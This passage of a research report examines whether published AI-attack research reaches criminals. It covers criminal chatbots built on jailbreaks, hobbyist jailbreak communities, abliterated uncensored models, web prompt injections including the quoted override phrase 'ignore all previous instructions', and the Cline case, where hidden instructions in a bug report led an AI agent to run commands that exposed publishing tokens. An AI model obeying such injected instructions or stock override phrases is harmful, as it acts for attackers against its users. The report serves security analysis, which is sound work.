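From 2023, sellers on the forums advertised chatbots that would supposedly help with any crime. The best known was WormGPT, and others included FraudGPT, DarkGPT and EscapeGPT. If such a chatbot relies on a jailbreak, the prompt inside it may show where the jailbreak came from.

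Lin, Liao and colleagues (2024) examined 212 of these products in *Malla*. Their findings describe the products as they were in 2023, but no other source in this section examined the prompts as closely. Only 14 of the products were services for sale on criminal markets. The other 198 were chatbots on Poe and FlowGPT, public websites where anyone can build a chatbot on top of an existing model. The researchers counted a chatbot as malicious if its description looked suspicious and it gave at least one usable answer when they asked three times for something like malicious code. Some of the people who built these chatbots may have been hobbyists who enjoyed breaking rules.

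The products ran on eight models, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 powered 174 of the 198 public chatbots. Lin and colleagues collected 182 jailbreak prompts, most of which were openly displayed. To recover prompts that builders had hidden, they used an attack other researchers had already published, which tells a chatbot to ignore its instructions and repeat what came before. It recovered 52 prompts from 54 of the 55 chatbots they tried. Their work documents this use of a published attack better than any by the builders they were studying.

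To find out where the prompts came from, researchers compared them with 744 jailbreaks that were already public. The two collections had similar vocabularies, including words like "unethical", "character" and "evil". This is weak evidence of copying, because anyone writing a jailbreak is likely to use such words.

EscapeGPT provides better evidence. The service's web traffic included the label "gpt-evil", and its hidden prompt told the model to act as a "blackhat evil confidant". Jailbreakchat, a public website where enthusiasts swapped prompts, already had one named "Evil Confidant", in which the model has "escaped the matrix". EscapeGPT's seller went by the name EscapeMatrix. Two people probably wouldn't separately come up with both the same odd job title and the same reference to the matrix, so the seller almost certainly copied the public prompt or wrote both. Either way, the prompt is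 connected to jailbreakchat, and Lin and colleagues don't trace any of the 182 prompts to an attack paper.

Other sellers used models that needed no jailbreak. WolfGPT and Evil-GPT passed customers' requests to older OpenAI models that had not been trained to refuse them, and FreedomGPT used an uncensored model. When OpenAI withdrew the older models in January 2024, WolfGPT, Evil-GPT and DarkGPT stopped working.

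The developers of one much-publicised criminal chatbot, which Hughes and colleagues leave unnamed, wrote in a farewell message that anyone could get equal or better results from ChatGPT with "a well-known jailbreak technique". They said their own product ran on GPT-J 6B, a small model that was free to download. They were complaining about press coverage at the time and had a motive to make the product sound harmless, but more critical forum members had been saying the same for some time. The developers didn't say where the technique came from, and they may not have known, because so many people had shared jailbreaks by then.

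The origins of WormGPT are just as unclear. Lin and colleagues class it as a model with extra training, but a forum member quoted by Dupont and colleagues says it passed customers' questions to ChatGPT along with a jailbreak. Lin and colleagues couldn't determine which account is right because they paid for access and never received it. Other customers made the same complaint. WormGPT's cryptocurrency addresses still received $28,325 between July and September 2023. Its developers then closed it, blaming media pressure. In 2025, WormGPT was still the criminal chatbot that came up most often in the conversations Dupont and colleagues studied.

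Even customers who got a working product may not have gained much from it. Sellers advertised their chatbots with prompts that asked for a program to exploit a flaw listed in a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Lin and colleagues sent such prompts to nine services, naming two flaws in a call-centre program. Twenty-two of the resulting programs ran, but none of those broke in. The models dated from 2023, and state hackers have since used Gemini to check thousands of published proofs of concept. Still, the adverts show that sellers expected customers to care about published software flaws. The jailbreak was only a means of getting the model to cooperate.

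Lin and colleagues also published the 182 jailbreak prompts, and 45 of the prompts that sellers had used to demonstrate their products, so that developers could train models to refuse them. If one of those jailbreaks appeared on a forum today, readers could not tell from its text alone whether the poster had copied it from the researchers or the other way round.

### News stories and security companies

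Forum members seem to learn more about AI from the news than from research. When Hughes and colleagues found members discussing cloned voices, faked video calls or attacks on company chatbots, the discussion was usually about a story from the security press. At least one forum had a chatbot that wrote posts based on news bulletins. In the conversations Dupont and colleagues studied, a member cites the journalist Brian Krebs's site, KrebsOnSecurity, for the unmasking of WormGPT's author.

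News coverage can also send people looking for a tool. In January 2025, a member of XSS wrote that news about GhostGPT, a new AI for cybercriminals, was everywhere, but that they couldn't find the original and wondered whether it existed. Another member replied that it appeared to be a bot on the messaging service Telegram that ran a jailbroken ChatGPT. The first member had learned of a criminal product from warnings about it, which is an attention hazard of the kind Bostrom described, though the warnings came from news reports rather than AI safety research. Publicity can also work against criminals, as it did when it helped to close WormGPT.

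Much of this news begins with companies that sell protection against the attacks they describe. Hughes and colleagues point out that these companies have an incentive to present small experiments as a major trend, and Dupont and colleagues similarly complain that the industry habitually frightens customers. Both are good reasons to prefer academics' readings of the forums to vendors' accounts, but the academics aren't fully independent either. Dupont and colleagues relied on Flare to find their conversations, and one of them co-authored the test they cite for the accuracy of Flare's AI system.

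The forum members were often more sceptical than the press. They dismissed FraudGPT as a scam and asked the seller of a supposedly powerful new system which model it ran on. Hughes and colleagues found many requests for free access to criminal chatbots and long threads speculating about them, but no significant evidence that beginners had used one successfully to learn hacking or build a working tool. Interest in these chatbots faded after early 2024, and members mostly went back to jailbreaking ordinary models.

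### Why borrowers have borrowed so little

Hughes and colleagues found almost no sign that members of criminal forums had taken up advanced attacks on AI, although their account of where criminals get new techniques seems to strongly support the roadmap concern. They argue that the criminal underground has "little endogenous capacity for frontier technoscientific innovation" because forum members lack the money, equipment and training for research. New kinds of attack therefore nearly always come from universities, security companies and governments. Criminals are better at adapting other people's technology and building a business around it. If they can't invent advanced attacks on AI, they can get them only from outside, and published research is the cheapest outside source.

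The two findings are compatible because criminals can depend on research without reading any. Most of what they borrow is a finished product, such as ChatGPT, a downloadable model or a script somebody else wrote. Hughes and colleagues say that success in a laboratory is a poor guide to what criminals will use. They compare laboratory jailbreaks with Rowhammer, an attack on computer memory that has largely stayed in the laboratory. Criminals will adopt an attack only if it is cheaper or more profitable than what they already do, and many already have scripts that work.

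Many forum members wanted AI to write marketing text, make logos, fill spam websites or fix ordinary code. The models did these things when asked, so these members, like the state hackers who only wanted translations, didn't need a jailbreak.

When a new idea did suit their business, members experimented with it. Some tried to manipulate chatbots into recommending their companies, and advised each other to build up mentions on sites such as Reddit, which AI search tools draw on. Hughes and colleagues trace this tactic to legitimate marketing. Members could try it using the many fake accounts and spam websites they already ran.

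The claim that criminals invent little is also less convincing for jailbreaks than for other attacks. Finding a new flaw in a processor takes expertise and equipment, but anyone with a chatbot account can quickly try many cover stories. Forum members can probably come up with simple jailbreaks themselves, and the member who thought of them as social engineering didn't need a laboratory. The argument that criminals depend on others' work is stronger for attacks that require computing power and access to a model's inner workings, such as searching for strings of gibberish that defeat its training. Forum members probably couldn't develop those alone and would have to borrow them, but so far they have shown little interest in doing so.

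More capable criminals may behave differently from members of open forums. In 2026, a Russian-speaking group planted instructions in an AI vendor's evaluation system. That kind of attack was missing from the open forums up to the end of 2025, so they would have been a poor place to look for advance warning.

Demand for difficult attacks could also grow. Forum members ignored them while easy ones usually worked, at least for a few days. As developers block the easy attacks, members can settle for a weaker model, give up, or look for harder attacks. Up to 2025, Hughes and colleagues mostly saw them settle for weaker models. The more elaborate jailbreaks of 2026 suggest that some members have begun looking for harder attacks, which gives them more reason to read papers than members whose old prompts still work.

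## Do jailbreak communities learn from papers, or papers from them?

Attackers seem to borrow jailbreaks from hobbyists, who break models for fun and post the results online. The criminal chatbot EscapeGPT used a prompt closely related to one on a hobbyist website, and state-backed groups have pasted public jailbreak prompts into Gemini. Research may be reaching criminals indirectly if hobbyists learn their methods from attack papers. But if researchers learn from hobbyists, a criminal's prompt may resemble one in a paper only because both came from the same Reddit post.

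### Where the early jailbreaks appeared

In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 15,140 prompts shared between December 2022, just after ChatGPT's release, and December 2023. The prompts came from three Reddit communities, six Discord servers, three prompt-sharing websites and two public datasets. The researchers counted 1,405 of them as jailbreaks, mostly because the people who posted them had labelled them that way.

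Most contributors were amateurs, and 632 of the 803 accounts that posted jailbreaks did so only once. Only 28 accounts kept posting for more than 100 days. The busiest refined and shared 36 jailbreaks across three Discord servers in 250 days.

To see how jailbreaks spread, the researchers sorted them into 131 families with similar wording and noted where each first appeared. Families usually appeared first on Reddit or Discord and tended to reach prompt-sharing websites last, 23 days later on average. The most widespread family descends from DAN ("Do Anything Now"), a prompt that tells ChatGPT to play a character with no rules. Its earliest example in the collection appeared on Reddit on 8 January 2023, and variants reached other Reddit communities and Discord about a month later.

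One family took much longer, 142 days, to spread from Discord to Reddit, apparently because the hobbyists who had it asked others not to post it publicly. They were afraid that AI companies would read the posts and detect it, much as AI companies worry that attackers will read published research.

Shen and colleagues didn't search research papers, so they can't rule out that some of these prompts came from one. The oldest family, DAN, is very unlikely to have, because it appeared less than six weeks after ChatGPT's public release. That left little time for anyone to write a paper about jailbreaking ChatGPT.

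The collection is now mainly of historical interest. When the researchers tested the collected jailbreaks on the version of ChatGPT that OpenAI released in November 2023, about 71% worked less than a tenth of the time. Sharing had also largely moved to prompt-sharing websites, which supplied at least three-quarters of the collection's new jailbreaks from September 2023. Some users of these sites packaged a jailbreak and a model together as a ready-made chatbot.

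*PrompTrend* (2025), a later collection, suggests that chat communities were still important. In it, 42.9% of jailbreaks were first seen on Discord, though that figure depends partly on which platforms the researchers monitored. Defenders who watched only formal repositories saw attacks after communities had refined them. Few of the attacks worked, with success rates of 2.8% for those from Discord, 2.1% for Reddit and 1.3% for GitHub.

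### How hobbyists say they learn

Collections of jailbreak prompts show where a prompt appeared but not what its writer had been reading. For *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023) instead interviewed 28 people who attacked language models, in December 2022 and January 2023. They started with the people most active in online discussions and asked each one for further names.

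Eight of the group had doctorates, while others had left education after high school or taught themselves. Some worked at Microsoft, Google or a university, and one managed the inventory at a cannabis farm. A few attacked models for a living, but most did it in their own time. Hobbyists and researchers therefore overlapped from the start, and a research scientist who jailbreaks ChatGPT in the evening can carry ideas back and forth between the two communities.

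Most of the people Inie and colleagues interviewed attacked language models out of curiosity or for fun. Many also worried about what these models might do and wanted to expose their weaknesses, and some hoped for attention or a job. None admitted to wanting to cause harm, although the researchers acknowledge that a criminal would be unlikely to tell them.

Ordinary users report similar motives. In the survey *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (2025), about 14% of participants had once deliberately got a chatbot to produce something it had refused, and another 14% had done so several times. They were about equally likely to cite entertainment, testing the chatbot's limits and wanting a particular piece of information. With this many people trying, jailbreaks could easily be invented independently of published papers.

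The interviewees described learning from each other. One said the scene consisted of perhaps a dozen active people on Twitter, who picked up one another's ideas in group chats and built on them as improv actors do. Others mentioned Reddit, Discord, Slack and TikTok. They shared much of their knowledge as screenshots, and a few enthusiasts collected the best examples in blog posts. One of these bloggers received a complaint that publicising jailbreaks had made jailbreaking a new passion, which is another example of the attention hazard.

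In the clearest description, given by a member of a professional team, ideas moved from hobbyists to professionals. The team had an academic framework for attacking AI systems, but it was designed for systems that output a number. When the team turned to language models, it went "back to square one" and did what Twitter users had been doing for the past six months. AI developers were also consulting the most prolific hobbyists' accounts.

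These interviews took place when there was very little research on chatbots. Hobbyists who started in 2025 had a huge literature available and may use it more. Nobody appears to have counted how often hobbyists link to attack papers or system cards, though Dupont and colleagues noticed some links to papers on criminal forums. Researchers were still studying how attacks pass from one person to another in October 2026, when *What Victims Take Away* (2026) investigated whether people who receive an attack go on to use it.

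### What researchers took from hobbyists

Researchers' borrowing from hobbyists is much better documented, because researchers cite their sources. Many researchers relied on JailbreakChat, the website that held the prompt resembling EscapeGPT's. Visitors uploaded jailbreaks and voted on whether they worked. Inie and colleagues describe one research team that took 78 prompts from the site and sorted them into ten patterns. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025), a study of how to detect jailbreaks as they change, also drew on the site and treated the votes as a sign of how well each jailbreak had worked over time.

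Other researchers turned hobbyists' work into new attacks. *Don't Listen To Me* (2024) catalogued existing jailbreaks, studied how 92 people wrote their own, and used the findings to build a prototype that generates jailbreaks automatically. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) extracted tactics from jailbreaks found "in the wild", first by hand and then with GPT-4, and used those tactics in jailbreak experiments. It also introduced WildJailbreak, a dataset for training models to resist such attacks.

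Researchers were still studying hobbyists' jailbreaks in 2026. *Blind Compliance* (2026), which compares jailbreaking with coercive control in relationships, analyses a prompt by a named creator who calls his work jailbreaking research. The researchers considered whether their paper might make such prompts more common or more effective, but decided it would help security researchers more than jailbreakers, because jailbreakers already share the prompts freely and few outsiders have studied them.

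This defence works well for a paper that only describes a prompt, but less well for one that improves on what hobbyists know. Someone browsing Discord in 2023 would have found hundreds of jailbreaks and a lot of argument about which ones worked. Shen and colleagues tested 55 of the main ones on a large set of forbidden questions, identified five that succeeded more than 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and released their code and data. Hobbyists had written every prompt, but a beginner could still save a lot of time by starting with the paper. There is no record of whether any beginner used it this way.

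### Who came first

Dates help settle where particular techniques came from. Hobbyists were sharing the DAN jailbreak by January 2023, seven months before Shen and colleagues published their study of it.

Hobbyists were also ahead of researchers on gradual escalation. One of the people whom Inie and colleagues interviewed liked to ask a model how to get more paper clips, then how to get a million tons of them, until it explained how to turn all the matter on Earth into paper clips. Researchers later described this approach as "Foot-In-The-Door". Hobbyists had been using it for almost three years when a member of a criminal forum recommended it in late 2025, so the similarity between that member's advice and attack papers is very weak evidence that the member had read one.

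By contrast, researchers published a method for generating strings of optimised gibberish in 2023, so any hobbyists who used them probably got the idea from research.

Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025), in *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, provide some evidence that hobbyists hadn't widely adopted gibberish jailbreaks. They collected 2.2 million chatbot conversations, including some from contests at the DEF CON hacker conventions of 2023 and 2024, and measured features such as length, vocabulary and predictability in a sample of about 104,000. On nearly every measure, jailbreak attempts were about as complex as normal conversations. Gibberish is extremely unpredictable, so heavy use of it should have shown up, though a few hundred examples could easily have been lost in the averages.

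In support of the roadmap concern, Creo and colleagues argue that if ordinary users are limited to simple jailbreaks, academic research may be the only source of truly novel and highly complex ones, and a published breakthrough could spread before developers can respond. This is plausible, but they didn't test it or trace where any jailbreak came from, and their data contain no example of a research attack spreading among users.

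Their definition of a jailbreak is also a problem, because they counted a conversation as a successful jailbreak if software rated both the user's and the chatbot's messages as toxic. This would include someone who swore at a chatbot and got it to swear back, but miss someone who politely obtained malware by posing as a security tester. Shen and colleagues, who relied on users' own labels, found that jailbreaks were about one and a half times as long as other prompts. Creo and colleagues may therefore have found simple jailbreaks partly because they looked for rude conversations rather than clever ones.

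### Uncensored models

Uncensored models are the best counterexample to the idea that hobbyists lead and researchers follow. In June 2024, Arditi and colleagues published *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, a study of how refusal works inside language models. People who modify open-weight models applied the finding and named the resulting method "abliteration".

For *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), Lin, Li and two colleagues searched Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models. By March 2025 they had found 548 models whose makers had used abliteration. The makers of 180 of these named the script they used, and in every case it was one of six that were free online. Three of the four researchers had also worked on *Malla*, the earlier study of criminal chatbots.

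This is a traced use of public code that implements a safety-related research finding. People who alter models learned of the finding, or at least of software built on it, and acted on it within months. They made uncensored models, however, and most had no known connection to crime.

They also didn't need the research to make uncensored models. Lin and colleagues found that the number of new ones on Hugging Face began to climb in April 2023, fourteen months before the paper, rising from 42 that month to 872 in March 2025. Earlier makers mostly retrained models, and many still did. The researchers identified 1,620 uncensored models made by training or retraining, about three times as many as were made by abliteration.

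Abliteration, the newer method, cost less than retraining but did not produce more compliant models. Lin and colleagues put harmful questions to a dozen retrained models and a dozen abliterated ones. The retrained models answered 78% of the time and the abliterated ones 68%. With such small samples the difference may be chance, but there is no sign that abliteration gave anyone a capability they had lacked.

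The lower cost became important in November 2025, when a programmer released Heretic, a free tool that automates the method. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), by the security firm 10a Labs, reports that the number of original uncensored models published each month rose from about 89 before Heretic to about 338 afterwards. Heretic accounted for more than half of the new models in early 2026, and the number of people and groups making them grew from about 640 to more than 1,055. These figures are approximate because 10a Labs used GPT-5 to classify the models and didn't have people check the results, but the increase is too large and sudden to be explained by misclassification.

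The tool came out seventeen months after the paper. Anyone could read the research during that time, but most people who now make uncensored models either used other methods or hadn't started yet.

### Who downloads uncensored models

Lin and colleagues identified 11,598 uncensored models in total. That was too many to test, so they used software to infer whether a model was uncensored from its description, its training data and the models it was based on. About three-quarters were compressed copies of other models, which run on cheaper computers. 10a Labs used a different method and found 3,471 originals and 8,164 compressed copies up to March 2026.

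The download total is weak evidence of how many people want a model that will help with crimes, because Lin and colleagues count any model without proper safeguards as uncensored, even if nobody has altered it. Twenty-five of the models had more than a million downloads each. The most popular, Mistral-7B-v0.1, had almost 20 million, but it is a general-purpose model that a French company released without such safeguards, and programmers all over the world use it as a starting point for their own models. The ten most downloaded models account for nearly half of all the downloads in the study, and most of them are general-purpose models of this kind.

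The applications built on these models are more informative. Lin and colleagues found 52 websites that used them, some of which served several purposes:

- 37 offered erotic role-play;
- 15 offered uncensored chat;
- 10 offered help with hacking or writing malicious code;
- 8 offered erotic storytelling.

One of the role-play services, Muah.AI, had more than 14,000 active users and charged from $19.99 a month. Others had reported that it hosted role-play prompts involving child sexual abuse. Its rules forbid these prompts, and it had begun to remove them. The researchers class all erotic role-play as a malicious service, but much of it is probably legal fiction for adults, so their count mixes serious crimes with mere violations of a website's rules.

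They also found 229 applications on GitHub that used uncensored models. Two security professionals checked them by hand and judged that most had benign purposes, but classed 14 as malicious, all for erotic role-play or storytelling. 10a Labs later examined 1,643 such applications and classed 411, or 25%, as explicitly malicious, including tools for hacking, fraud and malware. Malicious uses may have grown between the two studies, but the researchers also used different definitions, and a language model did the second classification.

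Programmers were publishing about 30 of these applications a month in mid-2024 and at least 140 a month by late 2025. The rise began before Heretic came out and doesn't follow the spread of abliteration. 10a Labs links it to Ollama, a program that installs and runs a model with a single command. Programmers seem to have cared more about how easily they could install an uncensored model than about how many they could choose from.

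### How hobbyists' models reach criminals

On three criminal forums, Lin and colleagues found 32 listings that mentioned uncensored models. Twenty of these advertised applications, including WormGPT, whose sellers claimed it ran on GPT-J-6B. That model dates from before developers routinely trained chatbots to refuse requests, so research on refusal played no part in making it uncensored.

In the other 12 listings, experienced members taught beginners to set up a model on their own computers instead of paying for a criminal chatbot. One shared a script for a home-made "DarkGPT" and recommended four uncensored models to run it. None of the four has a name that suggests abliteration. All were free to download, and the member was passing on other people's work.

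Hobbyists and criminals are therefore connected mainly by the websites they use, and don't have to know each other or share any aims. Someone uncensors a model so that it will write erotic fiction or stop lecturing them, and uploads it. Other volunteers make compressed copies, often because users have asked for them. Three accounts produced 52% of the copies that 10a Labs counted. Anyone, including a criminal, can then download a copy. Deleting the original achieves little because the copies remain.

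Businesses use the same models. Venice.ai, a company that sells access to AI models, commissioned an uncensored model from the creator of Dolphin, a popular family of uncensored models. Volunteers made 73 copies of the commissioned model. 10a Labs found 77 projects on GitHub that used either Venice's service or that model, including ordinary chatbots, coding assistants and at least one imitation of WormGPT.

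Under this arrangement, one person doesn't have to take all four steps from a publication to an attack. A hobbyist can read the research, understand it and apply it, and a criminal who has never heard of the paper can download the result. Searching criminal forums for links to papers would miss this route. The criminal may gain nothing from it, though, because models that never refused, and models that hobbyists had retrained, were available before the refusal research came out.

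## Have published attacks on AI products been used against real targets?

Running an uncensored model only defeats the safeguards on the user's own copy. Prompt injection lets an attacker use hidden instructions to interfere with an AI product that somebody else is using, such as a browser assistant that summarises web pages, software that screens job applications, or an AI agent that answers bug reports. The attacker has to put the instructions somewhere the product will process them, and if that is a public web page, anyone can look for them.

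### Google's search of the web

In April 2026, Google published the results of a search for web pages containing instructions aimed at AI systems. Its analysts used Common Crawl, a free archive that saves two to three billion web pages a month. They first used software to pick out pages containing well-known phrases, such as "if you are an AI". They then used Gemini to assess the purpose of the suspicious text and whether it fitted the rest of the page. Finally, people checked the results.

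The later stages were necessary because most of the matching text came from research papers, blog posts and articles that explain prompt injection. A would-be attacker who searches the web for these attacks will mostly find publications about them, and so can easily complete the first of the four steps.

Most of the remaining injections fell into six groups:

- pranks, such as telling AI assistants to change their tone;
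- guidance, such as asking them to add useful context to a summary;
- promotion, where a business tells them to recommend it over its competitors;
- deterrence, such as telling AI agents to stay away, or luring them to a page that never finishes loading;
- attempts to steal data;
- attempts to destroy it, by telling an assistant to delete all the files on its user's computer.

Google classes only the last two groups as malicious. Its analysts found few attempts to steal data, and the one example they show is a website author's experiment. They thought the commands to delete files were unlikely to work. Security researchers had published prompts for stealing data through AI products in 2025, but the analysts didn't see a significant number of attacks using them. They concluded that attackers had not yet "productionized this research at scale".

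This is only an absence of evidence, but it is more informative than most because the analysts had the published attacks in mind when they searched. If hundreds of criminals had pasted the 2025 prompts into websites, a search like this would probably have found some cases.

Google's search of Common Crawl would have missed many other attacks. Common Crawl skips websites that require a login or opt out of crawling, which excludes most social media. Google left social media for a separate study. The archive also excludes private emails and shared documents. A thief who wants one company's files would do better to email malicious instructions to that company than to put them on a web page and wait for its AI assistant to visit. Google's findings are therefore good evidence that published attacks are not widely copied on public websites, but they provide little evidence about targeted attacks.

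The analysts repeated the search on several editions of the archive and found 32% more malicious cases in February 2026 than in November 2025. They give no counts, so the increase could be small in absolute terms; a rise from 25 cases to 33 would also be 32%. The rise came after the 2025 research, but the timing alone doesn't show that the research caused it. Google interprets the rise as a sign of growing interest in such attacks but doesn't say what caused it. It expects further growth because AI products have become more capable, which makes them more valuable targets, and because attackers can use AI to automate their work.

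### An independent count

Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses from Common Crawl's October 2025 edition for their paper *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. They found injections on 285 of 24.8 million websites, or about one in 87,000. They found more examples through Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected machines, for a total of 15,387.

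Only 13 of these injections were meant to steal data. More than half were meant to disrupt the AI system, mostly with requests for useless output such as random numbers. About 4,100 contained instructions not to reuse personal information or copyrighted text, and about 3,100 were meant to expose bots, for example by getting any AI to include a particular word in its reply. Some injections had more than one purpose. Many of the people responsible were website owners trying to keep AI companies' crawlers away, and it would be odd to call them malicious actors.

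The injections on most of the pages are also too old to be based on the 2025 research. Khodayari and colleagues looked up earlier copies of the pages in the Internet Archive. Of the pages with a copy from a year earlier, about two-thirds already contained an injection.

The researchers searched for 3,963 phrases, which they compiled from research papers, industry reports and public demonstrations and then expanded with variations. This means they could find only injections that resembled published ones. Almost all the injections they found told the AI to abandon its task, often in the words "ignore all previous instructions". That phrase is so well known that finding it on a website is no evidence that the owner has read a paper.

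The search would miss instructions that are disguised, placed in images, written in most languages other than English, or shown only to AI agents. An attacker who had studied recent research might well use one of these methods. The attacks found on the web may look simple partly because simple attacks are the ones researchers know how to find.

The injections rarely worked. Khodayari and colleagues asked 13 models to summarise the pages containing 100 of them, giving the models each page in four formats. The models followed the hidden instructions in 81 of 5,200 trials (about 1.6%). Small models followed them most often, in 8% of trials where they received the page as plain text. These models could only write a summary, so the trials don't show what would happen with an agent that can spend money or run programs. A criminal who tried these simple injections and failed would have a reason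 to look for better ones in published research.

### What security companies have found

On 22 April 2026, the security company Forcepoint published Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*. The ten examples from live websites include a request for an API key (a password that one program uses to access another), a command to delete what may be a backup folder, and instructions to send $5,000 through PayPal. Others are hard to take seriously, such as a request for a poem about corn and an instruction to keep mentioning cows in AI summaries.

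Sewani argues that similar wording on several websites suggests "organized tooling rather than isolated experimentation". If he is right, research could spread quickly, since one toolmaker could read a paper and supply other attackers. But ten examples are weak evidence for this. Khodayari and colleagues found that 54 templates accounted for 95% of their injections, but several of the most common came from a single website that repeated the same line on hundreds of pages. One of these was an instruction for AI assistants to send the user to a particular address and then stop, much like one of Sewani's examples. Two other templates appeared on hundreds of websites, but they were only requests for random numbers or endless repetition.

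Khodayari and colleagues found no evidence of coordination. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* compares the Google and Forcepoint findings and reports that neither team found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

Sewani connects one of the ten examples to research. The example directs AI agents to a donation page and includes the word "ultrathink", which he says resembles patterns in academic tests of AI systems. But programmers had already been using that word to make Claude Code reason for longer, so it more likely came from programming advice than from an attack paper.

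Another example may have a published source that Sewani overlooked. It contains a long code, beginning with Anthropic's name, that is meant to make Claude refuse to answer. Sewani treats the code as fake, but Anthropic's developer documentation includes a code of this kind so that programmers can test how their applications handle refusals. Nobody could guess the random characters at the end, so if the two codes match, the website's owner must have copied Anthropic's, directly or through somebody else. A match would trace the code to developer documentation, not to a paper about attacks.

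*Fooling AI Agents*, published on 3 March 2026 by Palo Alto Networks' research team, Unit 42, mentions people deliberately triggering safety filters so that an AI assistant won't process a web page. The criminal group TeamPCP later used a similar trick to get malicious code past AI scanners. TeamPCP could have learned the trick from Unit 42 or from the websites already using it, or thought of it alone, so the similarity doesn't show that the group used the research.

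In December 2025, Unit 42 also reported a scam advertisement for "military glasses" whose web page contained hidden instructions telling an AI reviewer to approve the ad. The scammer used several injection methods on the same page, which suggests more effort than a prank. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack fooled a working advertisement checker, and it doesn't say where the methods came from.

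By mid-2026, Zscaler, another security company, had found two campaigns that used hidden instructions against AI agents. One was a payment scam and the other imitated a cryptocurrency platform. According to SC Media, one site asked for 0.0012 ether, a few dollars' worth of cryptocurrency. A Zscaler director suspected the scammers kept the sum small to stay within the spending limits people set for AI agents. Their wallet had received some payments, but none for that amount, so there is no sign that an agent paid.

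These scammers and the Russian-speaking group that planted instructions in an AI vendor's evaluation system had all thought about how their targets work. Both groups may have read the research, but nobody has found copied text or a statement that would prove it. Members of open criminal forums had barely discussed such attacks by the end of 2025, so the forums don't help identify a source either.

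### The Cline compromise

The best evidence that somebody used a researcher's attack against a real AI product comes from the case of Cline, an open-source programming assistant with about five million installations. Three detailed accounts are available. *Clinejection* (2026) is by Adnan Khan, the security researcher who found the flaw. *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026) is Cline's own account. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026) is by Michael Bargury, who investigated from outside, using an AI tool to search public records of GitHub activity.

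In December 2025, Cline's maintainers set up a Claude-based AI agent to answer new bug reports. Anyone with a GitHub account could file a report, and the agent had permission to run commands, so an attacker could hide instructions in a report's title and get the agent to run a program. That program could tamper with saved files that Cline's nightly release process reused, and then steal the tokens (digital keys) that Cline needed to publish new versions.

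| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 December 2025 | Cline's maintainers introduce the flaw |
| 1 January 2026 | Khan reports it privately, through GitHub and by email |
| 2 January | Khan's tests of the attack are visible in a public copy of Cline's code |
| 8 and 18 January | Khan writes to a Cline developer and then to the chief executive, and gets no reply |
| 28 January | An account called glthub-actions files a bug report containing hidden instructions |
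| 31 January to 3 February | Cline's nightly release process fails in a suspicious way |
| 7 February | Khan emails again and gets only a ticket number |
| 9 February | Khan publishes his findings, and Cline removes the agent within about 30 minutes |
| 10 February | Someone emails Khan anonymously, claiming to hold working Cline tokens |
| 11 February | Cline tells Khan that it has replaced all its tokens |
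| 17 February | Someone uses a stolen token to publish an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line program |

The unauthorised version was available for about eight hours. It installed OpenClaw, a legitimate AI agent, on the computers of people who downloaded it. Rizwan reports that the Cline program itself was identical to the previous release.

### Did the attacker copy the researcher?

Khan didn't want to test the attack on the real project, so he tested it on a copy he made under another account. The copy contained trial bug reports with the hidden instructions written out. He later told Bargury that "my test repo was public until recently", so anyone could have read them.

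The bug report of 28 January is no longer on GitHub, but Bargury recovered its original title from an archive. Like some of Khan's tests, the title contained an instruction for the agent to install a helper program with the same made-up name. The title also ended with the same request to carry on with the bug report as the example in Khan's later write-up. Two people working independently would be unlikely to produce such similar instructions for the same product in the same month, though they might choose the same name by chance, especially if both asked a chatbot to suggest one.

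The two texts are also unlikely to share an older source, because the instructions were written for Cline's agent, which had existed for less than two weeks when Khan ran his tests. The attacker's account wasn't among those Khan identified as his own. Bargury therefore seems right that the attacker copied Khan, which makes this a traced use of Khan's test repository.

The evidence that the attacker also used Khan's software is weaker. Khan had previously released Cacheract, an open-source proof of concept that automates tampering with saved files. When Cacheract doesn't install itself properly, a clean-up step at the end of a job fails without any output. Khan saw such failures in Cline's records from 31 January to 3 February and wrote that the intruder "may have even used my open-source tool". He says that legitimate failures of this kind are extremely rare, but a different program that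 tampered with the same step might leave the same trace.

The attacker clearly found, understood and reproduced Khan's work. It is less certain that the attacker needed it. Aikido Security had already published research describing the type of mistake that Cline made, and a skilled person could have searched GitHub for projects that had made it. The attacker seems to have been skilled, since the same account had used a different technique against a test project belonging to New Relic, a software company, just before the attack on Cline.

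Khan's tests still saved the attacker from having to find a vulnerable project and write instructions that its agent would obey. If the attacker had used Aikido's research instead, the attack would still have depended on a publication. For that reason, Shevlane and Dafoe would judge the practice of the whole field rather than a single paper.

The attacker may not have been malicious. New Relic set up its test project for bug-bounty hunters, who are paid for finding flaws, and Bargury thinks the attacker was one of them. The harmless payload fits that theory. So does the anonymous email to Khan, if the attacker sent it, because a thief planning to use the tokens would have had good reason to keep quiet. Even so, someone stole Cline's tokens and installed software on strangers' computers without their permission. A criminal could have copied the same tests and published something much worse.

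### Why "eight days later" is misleading

Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) opens by stating that Khan disclosed the flaw on 9 February and that an unknown actor exploited it eight days later. Both dates are correct, but a reader would naturally assume the attacker learned of the flaw from Khan's article.

The attacker filed the bug report twelve days before Khan's article appeared, and the suspicious failures began nine days before it. The attacker almost certainly stole the token before publication too, because the theft required Cline's nightly release process to run, and Cline removed the vulnerable agent about half an hour after the article appeared. Somebody used the stolen token on 17 February. It still worked because Cline had deleted the wrong token on 9 February, and the page its staff used to check showed no active tokens.

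Researchers who study ordinary software flaws often count the days between disclosure and the first attack. For Cline, the count should start from 2 January, when Khan's tests were already visible, 26 days before the attack. Snyk's account would give eight days. Khan's article came out twelve days after the attacker's bug report, so counting from the article would wrongly suggest that the attacker didn't need anything Khan made public.

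The article may have influenced when the attacker used the token. Cline told Khan on 11 February that it had revoked every old token, and publishing a harmless release would have shown that one still worked. But nobody has established why the attacker waited.

### Did disclosure make things worse?

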